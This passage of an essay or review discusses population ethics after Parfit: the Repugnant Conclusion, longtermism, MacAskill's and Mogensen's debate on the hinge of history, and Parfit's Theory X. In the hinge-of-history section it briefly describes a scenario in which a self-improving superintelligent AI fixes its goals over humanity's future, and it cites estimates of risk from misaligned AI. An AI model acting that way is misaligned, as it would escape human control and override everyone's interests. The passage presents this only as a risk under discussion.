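Nebel can accept Mere Addition, but he rejects the equalising step because at some point it trades away important goods for trivial ones. The theory still needs important goods that don't come in tiny amounts, or the Repugnant Conclusion will return for lives that contain just a trace of them. Nebel suggests that we may care mainly about whether a life is meaningful or autonomous at all, or about combinations of goods that only a fairly good life could include.

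Nebel's theory also implies that any series of lives from excellent to barely worth living includes one life that is not worse than any number of the next, almost identical lives. He thinks this seems absurd only because words like "excellent" are vague, as in the paradox of the heap. Pummer argues against this explanation in chapter 18.

Nebel thinks the most serious problem concerns risk. Suppose one charity will certainly give lollipops to millions of people, and another has some chance of freeing enslaved children. Michael Huemer, who raised the problem, asked how high that chance must be before we ought to support the second charity, however many lollipops the first could provide. He considered three answers. If any chance is enough, we should put all our resources into hopeless projects. If only certainty is enough, the theory never applies in practice. If there is some minimum chance,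 two charities might each fall just short of it but exceed it together, so we ought to support neither alone but ought to support both.

Nebel answers that we must support the important charity above the minimum, and that we may support it below. This avoids the contradiction, but it permits us to back the important charity however tiny its chance of success. He replies that tiny probabilities cause trouble for everyone who maximises expected value. Ordinary totalists must accept that a near-certainty of horrible lives, with a small chance of enough lives barely worth living, can be better than a guarantee of excellent lives. That is a good reply to ordinary totalists, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects both theories. Nebel says in a footnote that he now has serious doubts about incommensurability, on which the theory depends.

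### Options, caps and priority

Temkin has long suggested that "better than", all things considered, may not be transitive, which would block every argument of this kind. In chapter 9, Frick makes the less drastic suggestion that how good an outcome is can depend on which other outcomes are available. If the only choice is between ten people at 100 and the same ten plus ten more at 40, the newcomers have no complaint about being at 40, since nobody could have given them more. Once twenty people at 75 is also an option, leaving them at 40 is unjust, which makes that outcome worse. The argument's two steps therefore evaluate the middle population with different options available, so we can't combine them.

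A common worry about such views is that they expose people to money pumps. Someone who starts with the first population might swap it for the second, pay a little to move to the third, and then pay again to return to the first, ending up where she began but poorer. Frick could say that if she knows all the offers in advance, she has all three options from the start and no reason to leave the first. But she could still lose money if she didn't expect the offers.

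Temkin's chapter defends what he calls a capped model of ideals. Roughly, total well-being, equality and other ideals each contribute to the goodness of an outcome only up to a maximum, just as a gymnast can't make up for a terrible vault by scoring more than full marks on the bars. At some point, adding lives barely worth living would then stop making the outcome better. Parfit's objection about suffering applies here unless there is no cap on how much suffering can make an outcome worse. Nebel also objects to all views on which extra lives add less and less value, because they make the value of a new life depend on how many people exist elsewhere, even on distant planets that our choices don't affect.

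Giving priority to the worse off doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. Otsuka rejects Parfit's restriction of prioritarianism to cases in which the same people exist whatever we do, and Segall's chapter also concerns whether we should restrict the view like this. The simplest way to extend it to other cases is to add up well-being after giving less weight to each further unit a person has. If we take square roots, for example, ten billion people at level 100 count for 100 billion, so just over 100 billion people at level 1 would be better. Totalism required ten times as many. A prioritarian who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion needs an additional principle or a reason to keep Parfit's restriction.

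### Accepting the conclusion

Perhaps we should distrust our reaction instead. Large number sceptics say that nobody can grasp numbers like a trillion, so our intuitions about such populations are worthless. Some of their evidence comes from surveys in which the amount people would pay for a benefit hardly depends on its size. In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds the sceptics' case unconvincing and answers arguments by Broome, Huemer, Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton. Parfit replied that we can understand the claim that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be enough, even if we can't picture the numbers. If Mogensen is right, the sceptics haven't given us good reason to dismiss our reaction, though it could still be mistaken.

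Others say that we underestimate lives barely worth living, which might be much like those of affluent Westerners. Nebel points out that this reply makes a mirror image of the problem worse. Totalism also implies that enough lives with welfare just below zero would be worse than billions of people tortured all their lives. If affluent Westerners' lives are only just above zero, lives just below zero are only slightly worse than theirs.

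In 2021 a large group of philosophers and economists published a joint statement in *Utilitas* arguing that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be a requirement for every theory. The signatories included Campbell, who co-edited *Ethics and Existence*, and its contributors Greaves and MacAskill. One can agree with the statement and still count the conclusion against a theory that implies it. But the statement directly challenges Parfit's method, which treats avoiding the conclusion as more important than keeping a premise that looks almost undeniable.

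Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, question whether the main compromise theories achieve much by avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. On these theories, extra lives add less value as the population grows, so the theories resemble totalism for small populations and averaging for large ones. They ask us to imagine that humanity's future is vast and that most future lives are much better than ours. Adding one happy professor from 2023, with no effect on anyone else, would surely not make the world worse. But the professor lowers the average, so the theory must still give considerable weight to the number of people when the population is enormous.

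In a simple version, the value of a population is its average well-being multiplied by a figure that rises with population size, but by less and less. If the average life is ten times as good as the professor's, adding the professor is harmless only if one per cent more people at the average level would add at least about 0.9 per cent to the value. They would add one per cent on a totalist view and nothing on a view that counts only the average. Spears and Stefánsson find that two leading theories of this kind become nearly totalist. These theories still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about *all* excellent populations, but in countless particular cases they prefer a huge population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with very good lives.

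The result holds only for people who think that adding the professor's life would not make things worse. A defender of these theories could insist that adding a life that good would make a good enough future worse. Few people will want to say that, and those who do are giving up Mere Addition even for lives that nearly everyone considers very good. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas reach a related result from the size of the background population. They argue that the real world may already contain enough lives for many theories that don't simply add up value to agree in practice with theories that do.

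## What does the book do with Parfit's ideas about the long-term future?

*On Theory X and What Matters Most*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, quotes a passage near the end of *Reasons and Persons* in which Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If one per cent of people survive, everything so far may be only a tiny fraction of civilised history, which would end if nobody survived.

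Parfit's answer depends on the people who would have lived later. Counting deaths alone would give the opposite answer, because with eight billion people alive, the war that leaves survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million deaths. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines a future with ten billion people per century until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. That is 100 quadrillion lives, or more than twelve million for each person alive today.

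Totalists will find this persuasive, but Parfit also had an argument for people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness. They may care more about what Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods: science, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries, so extinction would prevent them too.

In an essay left unfinished at his death, Parfit imagines a gentler way for humanity to end. Everyone chooses to live a very long life, no more people are born, and history ends when the last person dies. Some pessimists wouldn't mind, because they think it wrong to inflict the suffering in most lives on a child. Some optimists wouldn't mind either, because they think an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. Parfit thought both groups were badly wrong, because people living over the next billion years might achieve so much. Roberts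 (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a more extreme position, antinatalism, on which extinction would be better than survival even if all future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off.

Longtermism is the view that making the very long-run future go well is a key moral priority, and its defenders owe much to these passages. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen names Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among those who think preventing extinction matters because so many flourishing lives could follow. MacAskill (2020) gives Parfit more credit in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the working paper that became chapter 12. He finds it hard to believe that anyone would have reliably put reducing existential risk ahead of other good causes without the work on population ethics that began with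 *Reasons and Persons*. But he uses the chapter to dispute another of Parfit's claims about the future.

### Do we live at the most important time?

Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he added that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe. MacAskill points out that Parfit never argued for the claim in print.

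MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might support it. One is the Time of Perils view, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that we already have weapons that could destroy us and will soon be able to make new pathogens, but that within a few centuries we will either learn to control such risks or spread to other planets. The danger has to be temporary, because if it stayed high for ever, humanity probably wouldn't have a long future to protect.

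The other is the Value Lock-In view, on which someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people or machines in charge at the time fix their values for the rest of history. MacAskill associates this view most closely with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think the technology will be artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. Such a system might improve itself until it was more intelligent than all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. Its goals would then determine what happens to us and to every resource within reach, unless we had managed to align them with ours.

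MacAskill tests Parfit's claim by asking whether altruists who care about the long run should spend their resources now or invest them for others to spend later. He defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much good one can expect to do by directly spending a unit of resources then. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if she said nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it would not have been.

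There is a simple case for waiting to spend. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, invested resources grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, their share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold. A delay of two centuries matters very little if civilisation lasts for billions of years. The calculation assumes that each generation of trustees shares the donor's values and leaves the fund alone, which is a demanding assumption over 200 years. Even so, a longtermist needs some reason to spend now, and the best would be that the present is unusually influential.

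MacAskill therefore asks whether we are among the most influential people, say the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live. His first argument against this, from base rates, is that before looking at the evidence you should reason as if you were equally likely to be any of these people. A billion people per century for a billion years comes to 10,000 trillion. If humanity also settled 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way at that density, there would be a trillion trillion people, and the chance of being in the top million would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it would still be one in a hundred million.

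Evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the order you see was extremely unlikely beforehand, but you are right to believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning would easily explain it. We notice the events around us more than those of other centuries, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to exaggerate it. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

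Raising the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A well-run medical trial with a conventionally significant result gives a factor of about three, and MacAskill sees no reason to give the informal arguments for either worldview much more weight than that. He wrote this in 2020. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the evidence for the Value Lock-In view now includes more than informal argument, but it would still have to be extremely strong to provide a factor of ten million.

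MacAskill's other argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, took slavery for granted and couldn't have known how long the future might be. We should prefer that this person had passed money on to us instead of trying to do good with it. Even in 1970, nobody had thought of nuclear winter. Influentialness has risen with knowledge, and knowledge will presumably keep growing, so our successors should be more influential than we are. He notes that this fits another of Parfit's beliefs, that non-religious ethics is at a very early stage and may make great progress.

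MacAskill takes two arguments on the other side seriously. We live on a single planet, so one disaster could kill everyone. For the same reason, any sum of money is a larger share of total wealth than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and one person can reach almost anyone else at once. He replies that spreading to other planets might not reduce the risk by much. The yearly chance of a large asteroid collision is about one in a hundred million. Ord, who puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, attributes almost two-thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence, which could probably follow us to another planet. Humanity may also stay on Earth for many thousands of years, so living on a single planet doesn't distinguish the present from the rest of that period.

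MacAskill finds the argument from growth stronger. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So fast growth must end, and we are most likely to invent whatever technology decides the future while growth is fast. But this argument too picks out a period of centuries or millennia, and rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out. He concludes that influence could easily peak in the next few millennia, but probably not in our lifetimes.

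This is compatible with much of what Parfit said, because his claim was about the next few centuries, while MacAskill admits he is assessing a bolder one about people alive today. If the decisive century is the twenty-third, for example, Parfit was right and MacAskill's advice to invest still stands.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition departs more seriously from what Parfit meant. For Parfit, the hinge of history is the time when our survival is most in doubt. On MacAskill's definition, living at the hinge entails that humanity will survive for a very long time, so if we knew we were at the hinge, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

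Mogensen shows that the obvious repair, appealing to the *expected* future population, doesn't justify the tiny prior. The expected population is astronomical even if we may soon die out, but the right prior is the average of the chances we would have in each possible future, and short futures dominate that average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. If they are, the top million are one in 7,700 of those who remain, so this possibility alone gives a prior of about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

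The prior probability is still low. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of more than 8,000, and nearly all of the prior comes from futures in which we have few rivals because nobody comes after us. So Mogensen has removed the most dramatic obstacle to the hinge claim without making the claim likely.

The reply to the inductive argument is more damaging. Earlier people can affect everything that later people do, so it is odd that influence should rise over time. Mogensen thinks it seems to rise only because MacAskill leaves out investment, and it isn't clear what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent creating more altruists, but he seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. If any use of resources for distant benefits counted as investment, all longtermist spending would be investment, and there would be no choice between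 spending and investing.

Mogensen also argues that MacAskill compares the wrong things. Someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know which does more good now, but MacAskill's comparison with 1600 covers only what people could achieve by spending. If the value of spending and the value of investing had both risen steadily at the same rate since 1600, the trend would give us no reason to wait. MacAskill would need to show that investing has usually been the better choice.

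### Theory X and what it implies

In chapter 13, Beard and Kaczmarek ask what Parfit's final theory would have said about extinction. According to *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, his published and unpublished papers already contain every part of Theory X. The theory has to solve the non-identity problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion (including when someone argues for it from Mere Addition), and avoid what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. That conclusion concerns an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living and everyone else has an excellent one. If good lives added less value the more of them there were at one time, while bad lives always counted in full, this population would be very bad if everyone lived in the same century but very good if they were spread over ten billion centuries.

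Two parts of the theory come from Parfit's last answer to the Repugnant Conclusion, in which he claims that extra good lives never lose their value and that no number of much lesser lives is better than enough excellent ones. The third part is the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, under which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. Parfit counts being created with a good life as a benefit, in the same non-comparative sense that Bykvist accepts. A girl who waits to have a child therefore benefits that child more than she would have benefited a different child by having one now. This solves the non-identity problem without comparing existence with non-existence.

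Parfit didn't say how the principle should weigh individual well-being against total well-being. A hundred people at level 100 are each better off than two hundred people at level 75, but the two hundred have more well-being in total. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit had already conceded that a view containing the principle might imply it. Blocking the conclusion therefore depends entirely on the claim about excellent lives, which faces the problem with roller-coaster lives that Arrhenius raised.

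Beard and Kaczmarek show that the theory supports Parfit's comparison of the wars, but not in every case. One exception is a case in which the one per cent who survive never rebuild, and their descendants live for millions of years in a ruined world with lives barely worth living. The greater loss is then between peace and the war with survivors, because no quantity of such lives can make up for losing the best things in life. Beard and Kaczmarek call the risk of losing those things for good a "P-risk" and think we neglect it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also looks beyond survival and asks whether a very good future is harder to reach than it seems.

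Theories that rank some goods above any amount of others, such as Nebel's, have difficulty with risk. One solution is to cap the value of ordinary welfare, at 10 units say, and give one of the best things in life a value of 20. A 25 per cent chance of losing it is then an expected loss of 5 units, which enough ordinary welfare can outweigh. But if we take that risk three times, the chance of losing it rises to 58 per cent and the expected loss to about 11.6 units, more than any amount of ordinary welfare is worth, so the three gambles together look unacceptable even though each looks acceptable alone. Parfit's theory can't use a cap, because under it extra good lives never lose value. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest instead that a small chance of a great good is only roughly comparable with a certain gain in welfare. Each person could then take the gamble without doing wrong, although many people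 taking it would together do great wrong. They reasonably describe this as a promising idea that needs more work.

Parfit also thought that rich people who see nothing wrong in how they treat the poorest are like those who believed they were justified in keeping slaves, and that we ought to give away at least a tenth of what we earn or inherit. This concern for the poor is in tension with a theory that ranks art and science so high. In an unpublished paper, Parfit considers the view that the ancient Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if it had cost them most of their great achievements, and that history would then have been neither better nor worse, but imprecisely equally good. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that terrible suffering must have a special badness, comparable with the loss of the best things, though they admit that Parfit never clearly said so. Without an account of how to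 weigh agony against great achievements, the theory lacks an important part, so their claim that Parfit left all the parts seems too strong.

### If creating people does not benefit them

Parfit's argument about extinction is simplest if creating people benefits them. Kolodny discusses the end of humanity in chapter 10, among the arguments for what he calls "benefit thinking". The table of contents of McMahan's collection lists three topics under the end of humanity: the interests of "non-contingent people", impersonal values and agent-relative reasons. Each could explain why extinction would be bad without assuming that creating people benefits them. People who exist whatever we decide may need there to be a future. Art and knowledge may have value that isn't value for anyone. We may also have special reasons to continue what is ours, as parents have special reasons to look after their own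 children.

Samuel Scheffler has developed an answer of the first sort. The New Statesman (2020) presents it as a way out of a dilemma about the environment. Because of the non-identity problem, we can't say that our policies violate future people's rights against harm, and a mere duty to do good seems too weak for such an urgent matter. Scheffler suggests that some of our strongest reasons to prevent a distant disaster come from the concerns of people alive now, who already care deeply about the existence of posterity. This explains why a world without successors would be terrible for us, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap between Parfit's two wars is so enormous. Our concern for posterity hardly grows in proportion to how many centuries it might last.

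Thornley gives an example of the reasoning that some critics of longtermism reject. You can give $4,500 to a malaria charity and save a child, who will live another 70 good years. Or you can give it to a group working against nuclear war and raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring 100 quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, that tiny chance is worth ten lives, or 700 years, so it looks ten times as good. Critics object that the child already exists, while the future people may never exist. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer illustrates the point with a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness. If you don't press it, Eve can't complain, because she never exists.

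Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible people could still have a claim to exist, since existence can be good for them without being better for them. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, makes a more general attack on person-affecting views, defined as any views on which, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Narrow versions let us create either Amy at wellbeing level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Thornley then adds a third option, creating both at level 10.

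- If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may leave her at 1 when she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too.
- If creating both is permissible, we may choose two lives at 10 over one at 100.
- If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was fine before.

Wide versions require us to choose Bobby when we must create one or the other. But suppose we decide about Amy first and about Bobby decades later. If we may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we may reach in two steps an outcome we may not choose in one. If we may not decline, having had Amy decades ago obliges us to have Bobby. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that result when parents know both choices in advance, and calls it bad luck when they don't. Thornley answers that a couple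 who knowingly chose not to have a child at level 101 would then be forbidden, decades later, to have one at level 100.

The dilemma is strong, though a defender of narrow views could accept the third option in the list. Frick already holds that an extra option can change how good an outcome is. The failure of person-affecting views also would not be enough to show that we should choose the nuclear charity. Thornley accepts that there are many other ways to resist the argument for that choice, and points out that expected totalism could require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living for a less than one in a million chance of securing a very long, good future.

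Bykvist defends one of the two claims from which many person-affecting views begin, that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. He doesn't defend the other, the person-affecting principle itself, so he can agree with Parfit that extinction would be a disaster for impersonal reasons. His argument about existence therefore doesn't make him an opponent of longtermism. Writing *Moral Uncertainty* with MacAskill and Ord doesn't make him a supporter either, since a theory of how to act when unsure between moral views doesn't determine how much confidence to place in longtermism.
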